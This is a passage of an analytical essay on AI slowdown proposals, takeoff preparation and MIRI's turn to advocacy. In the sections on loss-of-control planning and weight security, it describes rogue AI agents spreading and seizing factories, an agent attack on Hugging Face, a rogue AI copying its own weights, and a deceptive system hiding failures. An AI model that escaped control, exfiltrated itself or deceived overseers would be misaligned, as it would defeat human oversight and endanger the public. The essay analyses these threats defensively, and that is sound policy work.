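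Even so, a high chance of collapse is not enough to rule out a long shutdown. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, one planned for ten years would last 7.6 years on average and one planned for thirty would last about 15, even though the longer one is more likely to end early. The risk of collapse is a strong objection only if the world would be in a worse position afterwards, for example because of overhang, or if people would do little with the extra years.

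*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs well for ten years, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps and makes no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. If half of these slowdowns collapsed and each collapse brought the odds back to 20%, the first two figures would fall to about 58% and 35%, which is still better than no slowdown. However, the odds after a collapse could be higher than 20% if the agreement had lasted nine years and produced a lot of useful research, or lower if it left a large overhang.

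Kokotajlo is less optimistic and cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. He and his colleagues estimate a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

### Plan S and the chip factories

The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a long shutdown of AI progress. Members of the project take it seriously, but *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates it below Plan A because the deal might break down. People would have more time under Plan S, but no AI systems at the level of top human experts to help with alignment.

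Plan S would freeze AI capabilities but let chip factories keep expanding, slowly and under heavy regulation. One Alignment Forum commenter thinks this is a mistake, because several more decades of better and cheaper chips could make the eventual takeoff much faster, and the shutdown might then do more harm than good. The commenter would cut both the number of chips and the capacity to make them, and ban research into more efficient ones. These limits are meant to delay any country that leaves the agreement for as long as possible before it can resume the race, so that other governments have time to negotiate a new deal.

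A more drastic proposal is for governments to destroy the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines they depend on, and the equipment for building those machines. The reader who suggested this guesses that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild everything and train leading models again. A gentler variant would let research into methods continue but severely restrict the supply of chips. One supporter thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

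Both variants rely on controlling machines, which officials can count. Plan A also requires officials to decide which research is too dangerous to allow, and a small agency might struggle to do this before companies copied a new idea. But the most advanced factories also supply phones and ordinary computers, so dismantling them would do damage far outside the AI industry. It would also destroy much of the compute that developers could use to make AI safer.

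### Whether a hidden project could catch up

Under a halt, even a small secret project will eventually overtake everyone else if it keeps making progress. Under Plan A, legal projects keep improving until the mid-2030s, so the same secret project would have to advance much further to overtake them. A member of the AI Futures Project gave this as the main reason for hesitating over the plan to dismantle chip production. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be a serious advantage if there were hardly any large data centres, but would matter little if there were many.

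*Introducing Plan A* reports that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The same team estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, which is more than 1.5% of China's compute if China has less than a third of the world's total.

One reader was baffled by the estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to finish building superintelligence. In the scenario, governments pause when superintelligence is only about a year away, and companies publish nearly everything they learn.

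An author replied that the secret project would have far too little hardware. It would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world would have around 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. Legal AI research would therefore use about 200 times as much compute.

How long that would delay a cheat depends on how strongly research depends on compute. If the speed of research rose in direct proportion to compute, the secret project would need 200 years to do one year's work. It would need about 14 years if speed rose with the square root of compute, which is consistent with the estimate, and less than four if it rose with the fourth root. Whitfill and Wu could not settle the closely related question of whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Until somebody does, "more than a decade" is a reasonable central guess but too uncertain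 to rely on as a safety margin.

A secret project might also discover a design that needs far less hardware. When a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* asked about a rush to develop a brain-like design, the reply was that sudden improvements of this kind, working with much less compute than leading systems use, seem to be rare. If so, the risk in any single year is low, but it adds up over a decade.

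*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates about a 20% chance that a hidden project overtakes the legal ones or gets close enough to force them to act. This risk is substantial, but lower than the 50% chance that the deal breaks down or degrades. *Additional research for Plan A* says that further work could significantly improve the analysis of secret projects and find new ways to deter or detect them.

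### Stopping before AI can do the research

MIRI wants governments to stop AI development much earlier than Plan A does, before AI systems can do most AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that after that point, inspectors would have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. A secret project would also need far fewer people, which would leave fewer who might leak its existence.

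Plan A deliberately allows AI systems as capable as the best human experts. These systems could do AI research, so inspectors would have to monitor what enormous numbers of them were doing throughout the pause. If the deal collapsed in 2037, any company that still had them could start using them to build superintelligence the same day. If a halt that began before such systems existed were to collapse, developers would have to build them first, which would give other governments more time to respond.

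A drawback of halting early is that researchers would be left with systems less like the ones they need to align. If lessons from today's models transfer well to later ones, this matters little and stopping early is clearly safer. If they transfer badly, a long early halt could produce a lot of research that no longer applies when progress resumes. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that an ineffective pause could use up political will and let other countries catch up, but says that even a crude slowdown is probably better than none.

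Stopping early may already be difficult. Companies report that AI systems do a growing share of their research, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of that research is the end of 2028. That estimate left about two and a half years after Plan A's publication in July 2026 to negotiate an agreement and prepare the inspections, while START I took nine years to negotiate.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He believes Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so he expects that slowing the United States would slow China too. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. A government could adopt this rule without deciding whether it wanted a halt or a slowdown, and would learn something about enforcing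 either.

### What delay costs

A ten-year delay would also postpone whatever superintelligence could do for people, such as curing diseases. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of around 8.2 billion. For a rough calculation, suppose an aligned superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths from its first day. Each year of delay would then result in 60 million preventable deaths, the same number of expected deaths as a 0.73-percentage-point increase in the risk of human extinction. A ten-year delay would have to lower that risk by more than 7.3 percentage points to save lives on balance.

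Someone who accepts the Plan A author's estimates would consider the delay well worth it. Someone who thinks the risk is below 7% to begin with would not, at least if they counted only people alive today. Counting future generations makes delay look far better, because extinction would prevent them from living.

The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths at once is also very generous. A slowdown would keep many of AI's benefits. According to 80,000 Hours, AI frozen at its present level would still bring changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Under Plan A, the systems of the 2030s are powerful enough to cure diseases and raise economic growth to about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government supports people through a dividend. A slowdown like this would postpone few of the benefits, though it might give people little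 relief from the disruption.

Other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay. *Introducing Plan A* argues that as alignment research reduces the risk from AI, these other risks eventually become the greater concern. If the risk from AI starts at 40% and halves every five years, the first year of delay lowers it by about 5 points, and each later year lowers it by less. If a year of delay does harm equivalent to 0.73 points, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 14 years. If the harm is equivalent to only 0.1 points, waiting is worthwhile for about 28 years. With slower progress on alignment, the first few years would lower the risk by less, and with no progress, delay would not lower it at all.

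The loudest objection in Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so slowing down would do a lot of harm and no good. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that the case for slowing down fails if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, but says little would then depend on the choice. That understates the harm of slowing down by mistake. By the time governments realised their mistake, they would have spent years holding back useful technology, inspecting each other's data centres and building new ones in Mongolia and Canada.

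## Preparing society to survive a fast takeoff

Governments that can't or won't slow AI down could still make society better able to survive a fast takeoff. Solving alignment would not be enough, because an aligned system does what the people in charge of it intend, and they might want to build a weapon or stage a coup. Many other preparations can be made without agreement from a rival country, but some take years.

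### Which problems can wait for better AI

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for problems besides alignment, because some will arrive before superintelligence can help and some solutions work only if people start early. They reject the all-or-nothing view that such preparation is a waste of time. On that view, if alignment fails, AI takes over and nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve every other problem.

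"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It estimates that once AI systems do as much research as people, the supply of AI research labour would keep growing at least 25-fold a year (2.5-fold from extra hardware times 10-fold from efficiency), while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

To show how this would affect decision-making, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

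MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem to later AI systems if it will arise late and those systems will soon make early work obsolete. They see little value in searching by hand for new drugs just before AI takes over the search. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology for later, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it. They would start work now in three situations:

- The problem arrives before AI can solve it. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, for example, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.
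- The chance to solve it will disappear. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules on autonomous weapons or outer space may be hard to change.
- Early work changes who gets help from AI, or how soon. A government that hasn't approved an AI adviser can't consult it in a crisis, however good it is.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A government with a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer that deal.

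The test depends on the order in which AI systems gain different abilities, which nobody can predict with confidence. If systems become good at designing defences before they become good at designing weapons, more of the preparation can wait. But if someone puts off a problem and it arrives early, there may be no second chance to address it, so the test favours starting early when the order is unclear and the work requires few resources.

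### Planning for a loss of control

In spring 2025, researchers at RAND began a series of exercises on how the US government might respond to an AI system that nobody controlled. They ran the same two-hour scenario four times with 50 people in total, about a third of them current or former government officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Infinite Potential*.

The participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators traced the attack to AI agents that had spread around the world and begun taking control of factories.

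The right response depended on who had attacked. Participants wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

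Participants concluded that the United States had neither a plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out such a plan. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to Beijing. They also wanted a way to shut down dangerous machines selectively, which might require switches built into the hardware. Many of the machines come from foreign manufacturers, so officials could not arrange this during a crisis.

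The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would feel they lacked, but much weaker evidence that these measures would work, because no group had them. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future participants some of what was missing to see how much those capabilities help.

China has begun issuing official guidance on AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee had drafted a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services by December 2024, but even this guidance document took about nine more months to publish in final form, in September 2025.

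A plan also needs a trigger. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers have no shared understanding of what loss of control means, even though California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the European code of practice all mention it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of trouble, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled test but broke into a real company, so officials could argue about which level it had reached while the agents were still active.

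### Securing models and preparing for disease

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without training it, and a rogue AI could copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. Clymer and colleagues recommend protection against such copying as one of a set of safeguards, most of which would take more than two years to prepare. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing systems to be secure from the start, as security is harder to add once a data centre is running.

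Slowing a data centre's outside connection is a simpler safeguard. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, someone could copy them out in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take six months, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

This would suit a model that a company uses only for its own research, but not one with millions of customers, because the answers to those customers also have to be sent out of the building. Ten trillion tokens of answers a day, at about four bytes each, come to 40 terabytes, or twenty times the size of the model.

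Disease is a harder problem because AI can't speed up every part of the defence equally. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas somebody has to make, deliver and administer each dose of a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer. Even if AI had designed them in an afternoon, producing and administering them would still have taken time.

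The most useful medical preparations therefore work against many diseases and are in place beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens, and fitting indoor spaces with far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light inactivates germs in the air. RAND ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Participants rated better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need, according to a later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

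### Preventing a seizure of power

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. AI systems that ran an army or a government department might obey every order. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI itself, since it would be easier for AI systems to seize power with the help of people who already had some.

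Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests deciding in advance what an AI system should do when its sources of authority conflict, for example when a leader gives an unlawful order. Companies could stop small groups of staff from retraining a model to be loyal to them by restricting access to the weights and reviewing the training code. Opposition parties and allied countries could audit the AI systems that governments use. Chan and colleagues also want governments to publish key information about their AI systems, consider requiring AI to follow the law, and give citizens' groups access to AI that can help them detect and challenge abuses.

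Most of these safeguards need new laws or institutions, which can take years to establish. The people in charge when a fast takeoff began would also very probably still be in charge when it ended. US presidential inaugurations happen every four years, so a six-month takeoff that began at a random time would have only a one-in-eight chance of including one.

Governments will also need their own AI to keep up. In 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Fixing this means changing procurement rules, securing the systems and training staff. A rushed fix could give a misaligned or secretly disloyal system access to important decisions, which is a good reason to start before a crisis.

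### A six-month takeoff and a five-year one

Suppose governments begin serious work only when AI reaches roughly human level, and far superhuman systems follow either six months or five years later. Only the six-month case is a fast takeoff as defined here. The table gives rough judgements of what governments could do in each case, based on the lead times above.

| Preparation | Six months | Five years |
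|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | Draft a basic plan that relies on existing backups and switches | Build what is missing, rehearse, and revise after real incidents |
| Security of model weights | Restrict staff access and outside connections | Complete most safeguards and keep testing them |
| Medical countermeasures | Use existing stockpiles and warning systems | Install air disinfection and expand vaccine production |
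| Safeguards against a seizure of power | Rely on existing laws, courts and leaders | Pass new laws, test them in court and hold elections |
| AI tools for government | Give more staff the tools already approved | Train staff and replace the tools as better ones appear |

In six months, governments could do little more than use what they already had, so most of the benefit would come from work finished before the takeoff began. AI could help write plans and find weaknesses in software, but it couldn't fit switches to millions of machines or bring an election forward.

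A five-year takeoff leaves time to correct mistakes, although the last four of Chan and colleagues' nine doublings would still fall within the final year. In a six-month takeoff, those four doublings would take about five weeks. Even with five years, governments would need to finish the slow work during the first four years, when the danger might still look remote.

A government can't know at the start which case it is in. If it waits to see how fast progress is, it may use up most of the six months.

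### Slow defences and hostile systems

Critics of preparation can point out that defence may fall further behind attack as technology speeds up. Chan and colleagues think cyberdefence might keep pace, because AI can work on both sides of a largely digital problem. But a hospital or water company still has to install the fixes. Forethought concedes in its project list that it is hard to imagine a cheap defence against a nearby nuclear explosion. Governments would have to restrict the materials or watch the people who could build such weapons, and these powers could help someone seize control.

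Installing general defences early answers part of this objection. An air-disinfecting lamp, for example, doesn't need an update for each new virus somebody designs. Weapons that nobody has thought of yet are harder to prepare for, and a fast takeoff could produce several at once.

A more basic objection from supporters of prevention is that stockpiles and backup systems would be useless against a hostile superintelligence, which would know about the emergency plans and could work around them. Some of RAND's participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively even to the rogue agents in their scenario, because the agents had spread so far.

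Preparation is more promising against systems that are dangerous but not yet far superhuman. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes a loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse from one that is impossible to reverse. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand. People stopped and studied the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Better plans might help contain a somewhat more capable group before it could spread, but the next failure could be more severe than that.

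The objection matters more if a hostile superintelligence is more likely. Suppose a takeoff has a 60% chance of producing one that no preparation could stop. In the other 40% of cases, suppose there is a 30% chance of some other catastrophe, such as a coup or an engineered pandemic, and preparation halves that risk. Preparation then raises the chance of surviving a takeoff by 0.4 × 0.15, or six percentage points. If the chance of a hostile superintelligence is 90%, the gain falls to 1.5 points.

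Someone as pessimistic as MIRI therefore has good reason to put little effort into these preparations, but they could be well worth it for someone who puts the chance at 60% or lower.

### Whether preparation makes a takeoff more acceptable

Preparing for a takeoff could also make one more likely. Leaders with an emergency plan and a large stockpile may feel safer about letting AI companies continue their work, and companies could cite the plan as a reason not to regulate them. With the illustrative numbers from earlier, each percentage point added to the chance of a takeoff would cancel a two-point gain in the chance of surviving it.

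Forethought's project list acknowledges that a persuasive case for explosive growth could also encourage people to race. It tentatively concludes that the world should know what is coming, because leaders may already believe that AI brings power but not realise how frightening the speed could be.

The effect might also go the other way. An official who spends two hours in a simulation failing to stop a rogue AI may become more interested in prevention. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the kind of preparation. Monitoring for new diseases, for example, gives people little reason to build superintelligence.

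The objection is much stronger against one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestions, bringing the intelligence explosion forward. They argue that faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for a sudden improvement in software later, so the explosion would be more gradual. But nobody knows exactly how capable AI must be for the feedback loop to sustain itself, so speeding up research could start a fast explosion before society was ready.

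Supporters of preparation can reply that prevention may fail. Even the team behind Plan A thinks governments probably won't adopt it or anything like it.

Many of these measures would be useful even without a fast takeoff. Backup systems also help after ordinary cyberattacks, and disease surveillance helps with natural outbreaks. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life as companies build AI into complex systems. A country that limits the damage would keep more of AI's benefits.

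Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base a national strategy on resilience. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This makes their strategy easier to adopt than a halt, but it lets others determine how fast the takeoff is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary, and compare it to buying home insurance before there is any smoke. Their argument is fair for a written plan or a training course, but fitting shutdown switches to privately owned machines would cost far more. RAND's participants also worried about the switches' effects on security and civil rights.

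### Measures that serve both strategies

Reporting rules can help both to prevent a fast takeoff and to prepare for one if governments know which figure should trigger a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. By its own stricter count, Anthropic was roughly halfway to that point in August 2026.

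Independent audits also help both strategies. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside experts could evaluate new systems before companies use them internally. If the experts found a dangerous system, the company could hold it back, and the government could strengthen its defences against similar systems elsewhere. Protecting model weights helps both strategies too, since it keeps models away from secret projects that would break a halt and makes it harder for a rogue system to spread.

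A channel for reporting incidents could stop one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack. RAND's participants wanted something similar in 2025, and the United States and China agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. It could also help the two governments build enough trust to negotiate limits. But it won't help much in a fast takeoff unless officials can use it within hours and have already agreed what to report.

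Promises to share power would help too. If each government believed that the winner would respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits, both would have less reason to race and less to fear from losing. Such promises would be difficult to enforce against a country with superintelligence. Forethought's project list suggests that the US Congress could pass them into law anyway, because doing so would make the United States somewhat more likely to keep them.

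## How some researchers moved from technical work to advocacy

Several of the people now campaigning for laws and treaties on AI used to do technical work on alignment. MIRI's move to advocacy is the best documented, because the institute published its reasons as its strategy changed.

Researchers were discussing restraint before the campaigns began. In 2009 Carl Shulman wrote about arms control as a response to intelligence explosions, and in December 2022 Katja Grace published an essay urging people worried about AI to think seriously about slowing it down. Grace's essay probably had little direct effect on MIRI. A MIRI employee answering readers' questions under a post by MIRI (2023) gave more credit to Kerry Vaughan, who in spring 2022 had begun arguing publicly against building advanced AI. The employee recalled that MIRI had already joined in by the time Grace's essay appeared.

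Many of MIRI's staff had long feared that talking about how powerful AI could become would excite other people and speed up AI development. By 2023, many of them thought AI had attracted so much attention that staying quiet no longer helped.

### The research programme that failed

MIRI has changed direction several times since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. At first they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky then decided that assumption was completely wrong.

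| Period | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | Alignment |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with extinction risks and clear reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and decide |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy approach to alignment |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan |
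| From 2023 | Communications and policy |

In a programme that began in 2017, MIRI looked for an alternative to the automated training that produces today's AI systems. It hoped to find foundations that would make a system easier to understand and align.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

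The failure of MIRI's research is weak evidence about whether other people can solve alignment. MIRI kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't examine what went wrong, and its approach differed from those popular elsewhere. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about the rest of the field before the project failed, and they said the failure had not changed their view. Their case against other methods therefore depends on their arguments about those methods rather than on the failure, and researchers such as Paul Christiano dispute those arguments.

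### From research to "shut it down"

Before turning to politics, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better research plans, debating with other researchers and supporting some smaller projects. Soares later said that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths.

Three things changed the minds of MIRI's leaders in 2023. GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they had expected. Prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, spoke publicly about extinction. The public and politicians were also more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME* magazine's most-read page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In October MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, who had long handled its daily business, was now chief executive,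 and that technical research was no longer its top priority.

In January 2024, Bourgon said MIRI's new strategy was to work towards an international agreement to halt progress, explain the danger to a wide audience, and continue some research at a lower priority. He thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

One colleague disagreed in a note to the same document. They thought research was still what MIRI did best, and wanted more of it to support regulation, for example through safety standards. They also expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by influencing decision-makers in AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation.

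In May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wanted to reach policymakers, their staff, the advisers they trust (especially on national security), and the voters they answer to. Several people had told her to be more diplomatic. She refused because she thought that many other groups already took that approach, that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that cautious language would never win support for such drastic measures. MIRI left organizing protests and demonstrating frightening AI capabilities to others. It still wanted humanity to build superintelligence once people knew how to do it safely.

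The book and the draft international agreement followed in 2025. In a December appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) projected a budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. Much of the research is now on governance, though MIRI still pays for a small amount of technical alignment work.

Its leaders have taken slightly different tones in 2026. In July, Bourgon told the Portuguese news agency Lusa that a pause might make sense soon and that only governments could bring one about, according to ECO's *Abrandar IA é possível com intervenção dos governos* (2026). He said it was hard to tell whether the world already needed one. He wanted serious discussion to start early because he doubted there would be a moment when everyone knew it was time to stop.

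Soares wants developers to stop training general-purpose systems and work on narrower ones, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he says the United States and China should track AI chips as they would nuclear material. He thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or other country from reaching superintelligence alone.

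### Slow research or a fast takeoff

MIRI said it changed course because alignment research was moving too slowly, and did not mention how fast a takeoff would be. In 2020 Soares said his team was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard the problem was. In a status report at the end of 2024, MIRI said its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

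MIRI's leaders were worried about when dangerous AI would arrive, which is separate from how quickly it would improve afterwards. In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how long it would take AI to reach roughly human level in general. The median answer was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. Someone who expected human-level AI in nine years and slow progress to superintelligence after that could still have supported the move to advocacy if they thought alignment needed several decades.

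Pessimism about alignment was not enough to make MIRI turn to governments. Its leaders had lost hope in their main research programme by the end of 2020 but chose policy only in 2023, after public interest had made political action look more promising. Bourgon explained the shift by saying he had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope in communication.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the speed of a takeoff matters much more. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, even with help from AI systems. Researchers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. A deceptive system could also hide its failures until it was too late to fix them. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve these problems if governments managed a slowdown well, but he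 expects time to run out.

### Other routes

Kokotajlo used to be a researcher at OpenAI. He and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fast takeoff ends in disaster, and later helped write *AI 2040*. They try to influence policy by describing possible futures in detail. Larsen told Axios that he wanted the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

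Andrea Miotti, who proposed an international compute cap in 2023, now campaigns through his nonprofit, ControlAI. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British broadcaster LBC, he argues that reaching superintelligence more slowly would do nothing about the risk of extinction. ControlAI has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development to continue.

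A politician could hear three requests from people who share the same fear. Miotti wants a ban on superintelligence, Soares wants to stop the training of general-purpose systems, and Kokotajlo and Larsen want a monitored slowdown. A ban on superintelligence alone might appeal to more people, because it leaves most of the industry untouched. But it would need a rule for deciding when a system under development was getting too close to superintelligence, and nobody can measure that directly.

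Evan Hubinger, by contrast, now leads a team at Anthropic. In 2020 he was a MIRI researcher working on ideas such as AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of moving too fast, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The post drew tens of millions of views, according to Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which relays a *Washington Post* report. Hardly anyone had noticed when he gave a similar warning in 2022, while working at a little-known nonprofit.

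Hubinger reached a huge audience without leaving technical work. His job at a leading company probably helped, as did the timing, since AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. His case suggests that one person can do both research and advocacy. The hundreds of employees who signed the July letter on pacing AI development also spoke out without resigning.

### Whether researchers make good campaigners

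Critics doubt that people trained in mathematics or software can win a political argument, and MIRI's experience gives them some evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI had not foreseen how people would react, and Duleba later said she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake. In the same discussion, Bourgon said that negotiating directly with policymakers was far outside MIRI's expertise. US law also limits how much a charity like MIRI can spend on policy work, including its employees' time.

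MIRI's staff have gained policy experience since then. By December 2025, Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher had spoken to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about verification. MIRI said its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before and it wanted to hire people with policy experience. That is its own assessment, but governments had at least started asking its staff to explain technical questions, which researchers are well placed to do.

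A related fear is that early or blunt advocacy hardens opposition. One reader of the 2023 announcement thought a "Team Optimism" had already formed in reaction to what it saw as MIRI's despair. Another replied that the blunt warnings had first come from frustration with optimists who kept failing to take in the argument. MIRI acknowledges that journalists' reactions to its book were often polarised.

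However, AI risk has not yet become a partisan issue. According to Miotti, signatories of the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence included Steve Bannon, who advised Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A backlash could still come later, when a proposal starts to threaten particular companies or jobs.

Other critics think the technical work is too important to abandon. When Bourgon announced the new strategy in 2024, one reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but succeed in putting people off research. That June, after MIRI announced a change to its agent foundations team, a reader of its newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked why MIRI wouldn't want to sponsor research on the problems that a pause was supposed to give people time to solve. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. An employee commenting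 on the 2025 appeal called the agent foundations team a clear success and said its ideas had become basic to later discussions of how AI systems pursue goals.

The direct loss of research was probably small, since MIRI had only 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to a forum post by Roko, a user asking what the organisation was doing. MIRI's influence on other people's careers might have a larger effect, positive or negative, but nobody has measured it.

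Technical people can also contribute to a halt or slowdown without doing public advocacy. Kokotajlo asks hardware specialists to build verification devices, tools for auditing data centres without exposing private data, and kits that would restrict a data centre to running existing models. If governments suddenly wanted an agreement, they might have to wait for these tools, so building them now is useful even while political will is low. MIRI's dissenter made a similar proposal in 2024.

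### When political will is scarce

Supporters of the move to advocacy argue that researchers already have many ideas for reducing the risk, but that governments and companies lack the will to use them. Ryan Greenblatt's five plans for different levels of political will make it easier to judge when a lack of will is a good reason to change careers. His Plan A is different from the AI Futures Project's later proposal of the same name. The table's last column applies his scheme to career choices.

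| Greenblatt's plan | Political will | Work that would suit a technical researcher |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree on a long slowdown | Verification and large-scale alignment research |
| B | The US government helps its companies gain time for safety | Security and advice to government |
| C | The leading company gives up much of its lead for safety | Safety research inside that company |
| D | A small team inside the company has limited compute | Cheap safety methods the team can use quickly |
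| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Building political will |

If Greenblatt is right to aim most effort at Plans C and D, many safety researchers should stay in or near AI companies, because losing even a few good people would badly weaken a small team there. But someone who thinks the team has almost no chance would conclude otherwise.

Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, and the risk of an AI takeover is 50% in Plan D and 10% in Plan A. A research project that lowered the risk in Plan D by one percentage point would lower the overall risk by half a point. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points, so the research would be slightly better.

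Suppose instead that alignment is much harder. The risk is 95% in Plan D and 30% in Plan A, and the same research project lowers the risk in Plan D by only 0.1 percentage points. The research then lowers the overall risk by 0.05 points, while the campaign lowers it by 0.65 points, 13 times as much. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how Greenblatt and MIRI could agree that political will is valuable and still give a researcher opposite advice. The calculation also assumes that the researcher could do either job equally well, which will often be false.

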